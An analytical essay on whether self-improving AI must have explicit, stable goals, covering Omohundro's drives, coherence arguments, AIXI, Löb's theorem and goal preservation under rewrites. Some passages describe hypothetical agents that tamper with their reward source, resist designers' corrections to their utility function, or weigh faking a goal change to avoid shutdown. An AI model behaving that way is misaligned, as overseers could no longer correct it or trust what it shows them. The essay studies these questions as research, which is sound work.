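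So if the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. In both cases the agent can't choose a policy by comparing expected utilities. More evidence doesn't solve this if utility is still unlimited across the histories that fit the evidence. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already concluded that, in a similar setting, a computable utility function has well-behaved expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

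The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. Changing that assumption or considering fewer environments could avoid the result, but the simplest way is to use a bounded utility function, such as n/(n + 1) for n paperclips, which stays below 1.

De Blanc also mentions a stranger way to keep expected utilities finite, which is to make the utility function uncomputable. Suppose the utility of everything the agent ever perceives is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No program can compute this utility, and it has no upper limit, but de Blanc states that its expected value is finite for every policy. A computable utility with no upper limit would not have finite expected values. In a simple case, each program on a numbered list has half the probability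 of the one before. The length of the shortest description grows only about as fast as the number of digits in the program's place on the list, so the probabilities shrink much faster than the utility grows, and the expected value stays finite.

### A simple goal with an uncomputable policy

Even a bounded goal that takes a few lines of code to calculate can require a policy that no program can follow. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. A program can compute this goal to any desired accuracy by adding up the rewards in a history.

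AIXI's beliefs are much more complicated. It gives some probability to every environment in a very large class, including every environment a program can simulate, and gives more to those with shorter descriptions. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward across all of them. Some of the programs that describe these environments eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so AIXI's choices aren't computable.

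A program can approximate AIXI in a limited sense. As Wyeth and Hutter note, Jan Leike and Hutter found approximations in 2018 that are computable in the limit. Such a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a nearly optimal one, but it can't detect which revision is the last, and a robot that has to act by a deadline can't wait for the final answer.

Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to utility functions other than total reward, which forced them to decide what it means when a program stops predicting. One option is to treat this as the agent's death. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action has an even chance of giving 2 or killing the agent. If the first step's reward is weighted by 1/2 and each later step's by half the previous weight, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has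 an expected value of 2/3.

Another option is to treat the silence as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, both options give the same values, and a program can approach those values from below. When rewards can be negative, death may be better than going on, and a program generally cannot approach the values from below if silence is treated as death. So how a goal scores an early death can affect whether a program can estimate a policy's value.

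The argument from volition is about programs, and AIXI isn't a program, so it isn't a counterexample. But it shows that a goal can be easy to compute while the best way to pursue it is not. A real program with the same goal can only follow a worse policy, and two such programs may behave very differently because they approximate the best policy in different ways.

### Does a finite universe remove these problems?

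Most of these examples involve something infinite, such as an endless future, endless decimals or an endless list of environments. A practical critic might reply that real machines never meet any of these, and Hibbard (2015) develops this argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. The limit rises as the universe ages, but Hibbard calculates that 10^124 bits will be enough for the next trillion years. He therefore proposes that AI systems model their surroundings only with programs that have a fixed memory limit.

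On this assumption, the critic is right about every example above. If the future has a last day, a program can check every day for a press. If the options have finitely many digits, a program can try them all. A counter with a limited display can't show arbitrarily large numbers, so the paperclip goal becomes bounded. Even the halting problem becomes solvable, because a program with limited memory has only finitely many states. If it makes no random choices and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever.

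This makes the proponent's third premise true, but only in the weak sense that a table of utilities exists for any finite agent. It doesn't mean a machine could calculate them. A program with 300 bits of memory, about enough for 37 characters of text, has around 2 × 10^90 possible states. Running through all of them at a billion billion steps per second would take more than 10^64 years. Hibbard says that finding the best model by exhaustive search takes exponentially longer as the history grows, and that an agent inside a finite universe won't have the resources to calculate his formulas exactly, so it will have to approximate them.

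The reply also requires the machine to be certain that its universe is finite. Lloyd's limit applies only to the observable universe, and the universe may extend further. If a machine with an unbounded computable utility function assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to de Blanc's full range of environments, its expected utilities are infinite or undefined again, because a millionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. The button goal is much less sensitive to this doubt, since pressing the button today is the best action whether or not the future ends.

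## Does self-improvement force a system to make its goals explicit?

A simple thermostat keeps a room comfortable without storing any description of comfort. The proponent's theory requires a machine to judge changes to itself by its goals, and a machine like the thermostat can't do this because its decision process contains no explicit goal. The best-known reason to expect self-improving systems to end up with explicit goals comes from Omohundro. He claimed that they will make their objectives clear to themselves, and this claim started the LessWrong thread.

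### From changing itself to stating a goal

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk given in March 2008, begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro allows the system to have any goal and to consist of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

A powerful system can change its own software or hardware, and these changes affect everything it does afterwards. A chess robot that makes a bad move loses one game, but one that finds a faster way to search for moves plays better in every later game. If a change to its software accidentally turns the goal "win games" into "prolong games", it will try to prolong every later game, which would be disastrous by the standard of its original goal. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before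 changing itself.

Programmers may build a system's goal into a complicated algorithm without stating it explicitly. If the system can predict the effects of its actions to some extent, it can also predict that its later versions will rewrite themselves. Omohundro argues that the system should therefore make its present goal explicit, so that those rewrites serve it. Otherwise, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books.

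Numbers help when goals conflict, though a stated goal doesn't have to contain them. Suppose the robot also plays checkers, and a proposed rewrite would give it 10 more chess wins a year and 20 fewer checkers wins. If a chess win counts for 3 and a checkers win for 1, the rewrite scores 3 × 10 − 20 = 10. If both count for 1, it scores −10. A utility function records these weights so that later versions can apply them to rewrites nobody has thought of yet.

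Omohundro doubts that designers could avoid this by forbidding self-modification. A system that can't change its own code could build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of itself and change only that layer. The 2008 paper compares intelligent systems finding ways to improve themselves to water finding a way downhill.

### A round trip at $10 a leg

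The last step is to explain why the stated goal should be a utility function that the system maximises on average. Omohundro calls a system exploited if it loses resources without getting anything it values in return. In his simplest example, a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it will drive in circles and waste time and energy.

A fare makes the loss easy to count. Suppose each move costs $10, and each preference is strong enough to be worth the fare.

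| Move | Why the system accepts it | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in Chicago | | $300 |
| Chicago to New York | It prefers New York to Chicago | $290 |
| New York to Memphis | It prefers Memphis to New York | $280 |
| Memphis to Chicago | It prefers Chicago to Memphis | $270 |

After ten rounds the system is back in Chicago with no money. No utility function over the three cities fits its preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

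Omohundro points out that rivals have an incentive to find loops like this. Traders take money from anyone who has one, and competing species exploit each other's mistakes. But rivals punish only the weaknesses they have discovered. A system that inspects its own design can look for every possible weakness and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. He argues from the expected utility theorem that the limit of this process is a system that maximises expected utility. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), an earlier presentation, stated flatly that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

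But the traveller could more easily keep all three preferences and add a rule never to move to a city it likes less than one it has already left. Starting from Chicago, it pays $10 to reach New York. It then refuses to go on to Memphis, because it likes Memphis less than Chicago. It has paid $10 for a city it prefers to the one it started in, and nobody can take any more money from it, even though its preferences still run in a circle.

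Even a perfectly consistent system needn't store its utility function, just as the courier robot doesn't. Avoiding exploitation therefore gives a system a reason to make its choices consistent, but the case for writing the goal down depends on the earlier argument about later versions of the system.

Writing down a utility function can also save memory. A system that ranks 10 outcomes could store its preference for each of the 45 pairs, or it could just store the 10 outcomes in order. If it also has to choose between gambles on those outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs to compare. But if its preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, 10 numbers, one per outcome, are enough to determine its preference in every pair. This makes an explicit utility function convenient for a machine with limited memory, but it doesn't force the machine to have one.

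### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system already includes a goal. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), goes further and begins with a rational chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games. This is what the commenter meant by saying the argument was correct only in the sense that "P implies P" is correct. A machine built around a goal can be expected to protect that goal. The commenter under *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* added that AI programs weren't moving towards such a design as they became more capable, and were arguably moving away from it.

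The importance of this objection depends on how strong a claim Omohundro was making. *AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. The objection doesn't refute the weak claim, since one goal-directed design is enough to make it true. The strong claim needs a reason to think that most designs start with something like a goal or acquire one.

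A defender might say that a small amount of goal-direction is enough to start the process. Suppose a system consists mostly of habits, with one component that makes plans. Only the planner can deliberately rewrite other parts to suit its aims, so those aims would tend to spread over many rewrites. But this works only if the planner can edit the rest of the system, and the sceptic's built-in limit on self-modification would prevent that.

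Chess is a poor example for Omohundro's argument. Chess programs beat every human player and have a very simple goal, yet they don't copy themselves, seize other computers or write down their goals. A commenter in the thread thought they wouldn't do so even with infinite computing power. Others replied that such programs search through board positions and can't model anything else, including themselves. One defender admitted that Omohundro "fluffs this point" and proposed reading "sufficiently powerful" as "generally intelligent". That reading saves the argument for a general planner whose goal is chess, but it gives up the claim that power alone produces the drives and leaves out every self-improving program that is good at only one thing.

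A narrow program could take resources without having an explicit goal. Suppose a chess program's search sometimes fills the computer's memory, and the operating system responds by shutting down other programs. The chess program can then search further ahead, so it wins more often. Training that rewards wins would reinforce searching widely early in the game, although nothing in the chess program represents the other programs or the memory they were using.

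### Keeping a goal without stating it

Omohundro's argument about later versions relies on the claim that rewrites are unlikely to preserve an implicit goal. This is wrong for one common kind of rewrite. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. An optimising tool replaces the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which for n = 1,000 takes three operations instead of about a thousand. The tool can prove that the two versions always give the same answer without any information about what the sum is for. If it speeds up the simple thermostat's code in this way, the room stays as comfortable as before, and the machine still contains no description of comfort.

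This method has limits. No tool can check every pair of programs for equivalence, because that would require solving the halting problem. A bug in the checker could let a harmful change through. Most importantly, a rewrite that preserves every answer can make a program faster but can't improve its decisions. When a chess program starts choosing different moves, somebody or something has to judge whether they are better, and an equivalence check can't do that.

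One commenter in the thread first argued that an agent has to figure out its goals, because building a successor includes specifying what the successor will aim at. After an objection, the commenter made a weaker claim, that the successor's goals only have to be close to the original's, and the agent needn't state them or prove that they match. This leaves open how an agent could reliably build such a successor without checking. Omohundro has a point here, since a system that makes large changes to its own decisions would find a usable statement of its goal very helpful, though having one doesn't settle whether the goal survives the changes.

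cousin_it doubted that a system would get that far. With enough computing power, people could produce a clever jumble by simulating evolution, or by copying small chunks of human brains into a computer and prodding them, and cousin_it saw no reason why all such creatures would have an urge to stabilise their values. Someone answered that real evolution has produced only narrow intelligence, in animals, and general intelligence that is goal-directed, in humans, so simulated evolution should do the same.

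After a discussion with Wei that focused on narrow systems, cousin_it concluded that a dangerous self-improving AI need not go through a value freeze. An AI that understood only nanotechnology or exotic physics might be enough to destroy humanity. A commenter replied that this would be more like an accident with a dangerous tool than a catastrophe caused by AI. That may be a fair classification, but the example still counts against the prediction that such an AI would first work out its goals and freeze them.

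### What a planner learns about itself

A better reply in the same thread applies even to an agent that never builds a successor. To choose well, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, including its own later choices, so its model of the world has to include a model of itself. If it looks for the simplest model that fits, it will probably model itself as pursuing certain goals.

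To decide whether to recharge now, a delivery robot does have to predict which route it will take tomorrow. But it can get the right answer by running its own route-choosing code on tomorrow's orders, without any statement of its goal. A short description becomes useful when running the code is too slow. A description like "minimise late parcels" that predicted 95% of the robot's choices would be more useful for most purposes than simulating millions of lines of code. If the robot were cousin_it's jumble, there might be no short description that predicted its choices much better than chance.

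A description of a goal becomes an explicit goal only when the decision process starts to use it, for instance to approve or reject rewrites. The blue-shooting robot's side module could form a theory of the robot's goal without any effect on the laser. Once the decision process uses the description, the 5% of choices that it got wrong start to matter. Perhaps the delivery robot used to wait for an injured cyclist even when this made a parcel late. If it now judges rewrites by "minimise late parcels", it will approve one that removes the waiting, and working out its goal will have changed its behaviour.

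### Must a system that can't be exploited maximise expected utility?

Yudkowsky defended the exploitation argument at length in 2019. Bales, a philosopher, traces it to him and Omohundro in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. The argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI will avoid being exploited, that only agents that act as if they maximise expected utility can avoid it, and that we should therefore expect advanced AI to act that way. Bales and several other writers reject the argument, though they don't all object to the same step.

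In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts the mathematical result that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better. He objects that this rules out very little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the reason, familiar from Dewey's construction, that any behaviour, goal-directed or not, fits some utility function.

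The same is true of the $300 journey. The traveller has lost money for nothing only if it cares about which city it is in. If it enjoys the driving, it has bought thirty trips it wanted at $10 each. Nobody can tell from the journey alone whether the traveller was exploited.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity may be one such connection, as the commenter who cited Dewey suggested. If capable machines tend to have short goals, such as "be in Memphis", we can learn a lot about them from expected utility theory. But the claim that they tend to have short goals is a guess, and no coherence theorem proves it.

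A critic of Shah also argued in 2026 that nearly any training process that scores later results will penalize strategies that run in circles, much as natural selection penalizes animals that waste energy. Systems that would keep making circular trades forever are possible in theory, but training would eliminate them. I see no good answer to this as a prediction about trained systems, and Shah's supporters have mostly not tried to give one.

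They reply that the prediction depends on the scoring. Once training makes outcomes matter to a system, we can infer a good deal from exploitation arguments about how it will pursue them, but those arguments don't establish that outcomes matter to it in the first place.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, though her title describes a pressure toward such behavior, not a proof that it must arise. The traveller illustrates how such a pressure might work. If it cares about its money and can edit itself, it has a reason to drop one of its three circular preferences. Dropping the preference for Memphis over New York makes New York its favourite city. Dropping New York over Chicago makes Chicago its favourite, and dropping Chicago over Memphis makes Memphis its favourite. All three changes stop the losses equally well, so the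 pressure to become consistent doesn't determine which goal the traveller ends up with.

### Options that a system doesn't rank

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the step that Shah had granted. He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. His main counterexample is an agent that violates the completeness axiom because, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

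Suppose a museum's purchasing program prefers a painting to the same painting with a scratched frame, but has no preference between a manuscript and either version of the painting. The manuscript can't be tied with both versions, because then they would be tied with each other. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the undamaged painting a higher number than the scratched one and give the manuscript a number equal to both.

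Without a further rule, a dealer could exploit the program. It might trade the painting for the manuscript, then the manuscript for the scratched painting, and end up with a worse painting than it started with. Thornley proposes a rule like the traveller's, that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the program has given up the undamaged painting, it refuses the scratched one and keeps the manuscript. It avoids this loss without ranking the manuscript against the painting.

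A counterargument applies to systems that can redesign themselves. Suppose the program's gaps arise because it contains two evaluators, one for beauty and one for historical interest, and each can veto a swap. One of two offers will arrive tomorrow, with equal probability. The first would add 3 points of beauty and lose 1 point of historical interest, and the second would do the reverse. The program will currently refuse either offer. If it changed itself today to accept whichever arrives, the expected gain on each score would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 point, so both evaluators would approve the change. A program that kept making such changes would come closer to maximising a weighted sum of the two scores. Omohundro made a similar point when he said that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational.

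The bargain requires evaluators that can predict the offers and commit in advance, and it lets the program gain something rather than avoid a loss. So a system with incomplete preferences may have a reason to complete them, but it can leave them incomplete without being exploited. Designers might even want some preferences to stay incomplete. Thornley has since proposed building AI systems that have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they won't give anything up to influence when it happens.

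### Improvement by what standard?

A simpler argument for goals is that nothing can improve without a standard of improvement. If a rewrite makes a program twice as fast but doubles the memory it uses, calling it an improvement means giving speed more weight than memory. Similarly, one commenter under *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* thought that a general-purpose maximiser with a blank utility function would do nothing, since it would have no reason to prefer one action, or one rewrite, to another.

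The argument is sound, but it shows only that a standard exists somewhere. The proponent also needs that standard to be one of the system's own goals. For example, a chess program might assign each piece a value and count a bishop as 3 pawns. If that figure rises to 3.3 over a few months and the program wins more games, the change could have happened in several ways.

The program might contain the aim of winning games and a model of how it plays. If it predicts that valuing bishops more highly will lead to more wins, it raises their value. Its standard for judging changes is then an explicit goal, and Omohundro's argument applies in full.

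Alternatively, a script outside the program might make a copy with a random change, play 1,000 games between the old and new versions, and keep the winner. The standard for improvement is in the script, while the program contains piece values and a search routine and has no access to the results. The program gets better at chess just as reliably. If someone rewrites the script to reward short games, the program will start getting better at short games, even though no goal inside it has changed.

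Selection may also involve no score. Suppose people copy chess programs from one another, with small alterations, and delete the ones they don't like. If people like strong opponents, the bishop's value may rise to 3.3. If they like to beat the program, the surviving programs may get worse at chess while becoming more common. An observer can say afterwards that the programs got better at being copied, but nobody tested them for that, and no program or person had it as a goal.

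The finished programs could be identical, so nobody could tell from the number 3.3 which process produced it. But the processes would respond differently to a change in the rules. If bishops could move only one square at a time, the program with a goal and a model of its play could lower the bishop's value before its next game. The script would need many more games to find a better number, and the copied programs would change only as people's choices changed.

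A defender of the proponent could reply that the script is part of the self-improving system, and that the program and script together contain a standard. That boundary is reasonable under the broad definition of self-improvement, which covers even code-tidying tools. But then the goal belongs to the combined system, and the part that plays chess can be copied, sold and run without the script. In the case of the copied programs, a larger boundary would include many people who want different things, but still no goal of making programs that spread.

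## Do goals survive when a system rewrites itself?

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to write its goal down so that its later versions would serve that goal. Whether they do depends partly on which goal the system uses to judge a rewrite. Suppose a factory robot's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is considering a rewrite that would change its only goal to making thumbtacks. It expects to make 1,000 paperclips and no thumbtacks a day if it keeps its current goal, and 20 paperclips and 3,000 thumbtacks a day if it accepts the rewrite.

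The rewrite scores 20 under the robot's present goal and making no change scores 1,000, so the robot rejects the rewrite. A robot that judged changes by the goal it would have afterwards would accept it, because the rewrite scores 3,000 under that goal and making no change scores 0. According to the present-goal argument, an advanced system will keep its goal because it will judge changes by the goal it already has. The thermostat that could edit its own comfort band instead judged changes by the goal it would have after the edit.

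### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A utility of 1 at every step then totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent keeps its goal, it plays well and averages 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. If it types the command, it will stop trying to win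 and average only 0.1 per step by its original utility function, for a total of 1.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the command differently:

| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Present or future policy | 5 | 10 |
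| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and Everitt and colleagues proved that no other policy can score higher by that agent's way of calculating value. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly predicts that it will keep playing as before, so it may type the command by accident. The realistic agent refuses to type it. If this agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal for that goal in the situations it reaches.

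Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties at random. Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so.

So the present-goal argument works for an agent that foresees how a rewrite will affect its later choices and scores those choices by its present goal. A self-improving program may do neither, since it can also improve through random changes and selection.

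Even a realistic agent reliably keeps its goal only if it makes no mistakes. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of damaging the goal unnoticed, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The theorem also covers the utility function but not the information fed into it. The chess agent's goal is a high reward, so it could keep that goal and tamper with the chessboard program that sends the rewards.

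Stable goals can also be unwelcome. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built the agent to replace its utility function as it learns more about what people want, it has a reason to switch off the learning, because the replacement looks like a mistake when judged by its current function.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

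Southan, Ward and Semler doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to its goals by doing so. A robot that has stopped wanting paperclips doesn't fail by its own standards when it makes none, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time. Their argument is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

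The natural objection is that the robot still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it. If a mechanism in the robot picks whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips, it will not pick one that ends paperclip production. This seems right about a robot with that mechanism, however we define "irrational". But a hedonistic agent has a different mechanism, and calling the agent rational won't make it calculate like a realistic agent.

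### Changing only after a proof

A realistic agent still has to find out what a rewrite would do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest way to do this in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. One part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite is useful. When it finds one, the program carries out that rewrite.

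For example, a chess robot might prove that a new search routine always returns the same moves as the old one in half the time. It must also prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, since switching might mean missing an even better routine. Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal because of this second requirement. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, and in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) he mentions rewrites that destroy the proof searcher itself. It can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one.

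These proofs are only as reliable as their axioms. Hibbard objects that any proof about the environment depends on assumed prior probabilities, so it is no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation. This objection applies strongly to a proof that a new strategy will win more games against human opponents, but less to the proof about the two search routines, which is ordinary mathematics as long as the hardware works.

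### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Suppose a robot plans to hand over control to a successor that has the same axioms and acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The robot can't check those proofs in advance, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Since the two share their axioms, the guarantee also covers the robot's own proofs.

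A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a guarantee for a robot whose axioms are consistent and include ordinary arithmetic. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can prove S itself. If the system could prove that every statement it can prove is true, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true". By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, which only an inconsistent system can do.

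In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for self-modifying AI that became known as the Löbian obstacle. The machine can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, and wanting its successor to be trustworthy doesn't change this.

The robot could vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would then need a weaker one still, and after enough generations the successors might be able to prove very little. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports two ways around this. Each constructs an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. The paper also suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*,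 a post about this research, likewise preferred to assume that one level of the learning system stays fixed, reasoning that the rest could still become very powerful.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), it makes most standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem follows in these logics from three ordinary assumptions: agents believe what follows from their beliefs, believe that they hold those beliefs, and believe whatever the logic can prove. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

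### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is always right. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) built on this with some first theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

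Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every observation it might make. Suppose one plan is to rewire itself on Monday so that it will turn left on Friday, and another is just to turn left on Friday. If only outward behaviour affects the results, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every future choice in advance has no decisions left to trust to a successor. A realistic agent can't predict everything a cleverer successor will do. So they consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, and show that it can get stuck.

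In one of their examples, an agent must press a red or green button, forget doing so, and then choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it is 80% sure that its other choice will be red. Pressing red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. If it could rewire itself to make the other choice green, it would do so and collect the $10, because it doesn't trust its other self to choose green, even though both have the same goal.

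To prove that this second agent never prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it faces no such traps. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and sketch replacements, one of which is that the agent correctly anticipates its own best later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* requires only that the agent know these approximately. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choices by at most $1, no rewrite will look more than $1 better than leaving itself alone. The agent still has to reduce that error towards zero as it learns, and the result does not guarantee that it will.

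### Testing a successor instead

Engineers usually test a new version of a program rather than prove theorems about it. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior, as opposed to its code, has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. One such property is never heating a room that is already above 21 °C. So if having a goal means behaving in a certain way, there is no general test for whether a rewritten system still has it.

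*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to automated gates, the reviewers and test suites that accept or reject a proposed update. Suppose the current program fails at a task, and the gate should accept an update exactly when the new program succeeds. Someone can write a new program that runs the gate on itself, then fails if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Hiding the gate's code makes this program harder to write, but the program still exists. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either, if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every update.

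The limit leaves room for proofs about particular programs, especially programs designed to be easy to check. A gate can accept only updates that come with a proof. If its axioms are sound, it will never accept a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it will reject infinitely many good ones. Proving that an update is better also requires proving that the old program fails, and if the old program fails by running forever, there may be no proof that it does. The Gödel machine misses good updates for this reason.

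Most gates set a time limit and check a fixed number of updates. Within those limits, a gate can find an update that scores better whenever there is one, but the score can rise while the program gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which this happens. In a version with ten tasks, the original program can solve all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another, so it scores 1 and can solve nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks.

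Nobody changed the test or tried to cheat it. The goal survived all five updates if it was to solve tasks within the time limit, but if it was simply to solve the tasks, the system lost half of it while every check showed progress. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

### A goal whose words stop applying

A system can keep the text of its goal and lose track of what the text refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the AI researcher de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It learned classical physics and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Then it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The present-goal argument can't guide the agent here, because the agent can't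 use its present goal to score anything in the new model.

De Blanc proposes translating between the models. He looks for the translations, one in each direction, that make each model's predictions about the agent's movements and observations match the other's as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five. The best translation he found matched the old right-hand end with the new one, as most people would.

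The same translation is less reassuring for a different goal. It matches the middle of the five positions with the old second and third positions, at about 50% each. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would earn full marks under its translated goal and the middle one would earn half marks, though no position earned half marks under the original goal. The agent would acquire this partial preference for the middle just by learning that the corridor was longer, without deciding to change its goal.

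De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. An agent can avoid the problem by caring only about its own observations, as AIXI does, but then it may prefer a comfortable thermometer reading to a comfortable room. Even precise definitions don't avoid the problem. The metre is defined using the speed of light in a vacuum, so its definition depends on a physical theory that could turn out to be wrong. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed fire released, would have to decide whether the order was meaningless or meant something else.

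### Changes that the present goal approves

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) recounts three situations in which Omohundro said a system would want to change its utility function. The system might care about the function's form, for instance if its designers made it value having goals that people can read. The function might take up so much memory that a shorter one would serve the same ends better. Or the system might gain by showing others that its goals had changed, as when it adds a desire for revenge to make its threats believable.

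Miller and colleagues develop the third case with a story in which the programmers of a paperclip-making AI become afraid of it and consider switching it off. In their made-up numbers, if the AI openly keeps its goal, it has a 10% chance of staying on and making a million paperclips, for an average of 100,000. If it really changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, they leave it on and it makes 400,000. It could also fake the change. If it has a 30% chance of fooling them, faking yields 300,000 on average, so a real change serves its present goal better. If the chance is above 40%, faking is better.

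The AI can't simply keep its old goal and behave as if it had the new one, because the programmers can see something of the goal itself. They know that an AI cooperating only out of fear would stop once it no longer had to. Miller and colleagues therefore expect such goal changes mainly when an AI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make them.

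The theorems about stable goals don't cover these cases. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, and Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects results. Both assumptions fail when somebody inspects the agent's goals and rewards or punishes it for them.

The present-goal argument still holds, because the AI approved the change using the goal it had at the time. But the argument no longer supports the prediction that the goal stays the same. Later in the story, the AI gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole, which cuts the weight of paperclips from a half to a third. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it doesn't want to. Miller and colleagues expect goals to change much more if AIs compete fiercely with each other, until the survivors all have nearly the same goal.

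### Could an AI decide that its goal is worthless?

People sometimes change their goals without any bargain of this kind. Someone may give years to a political cause and then devote herself to her family because she has come to see her life differently. Defenders of stable goals usually answer that people never had a single final goal, only a shifting mix of instincts and social influences. This probably explains many cases. But it also shows that a mind can be intelligent without a single final goal, so an AI's intelligence doesn't imply that it has one to protect.

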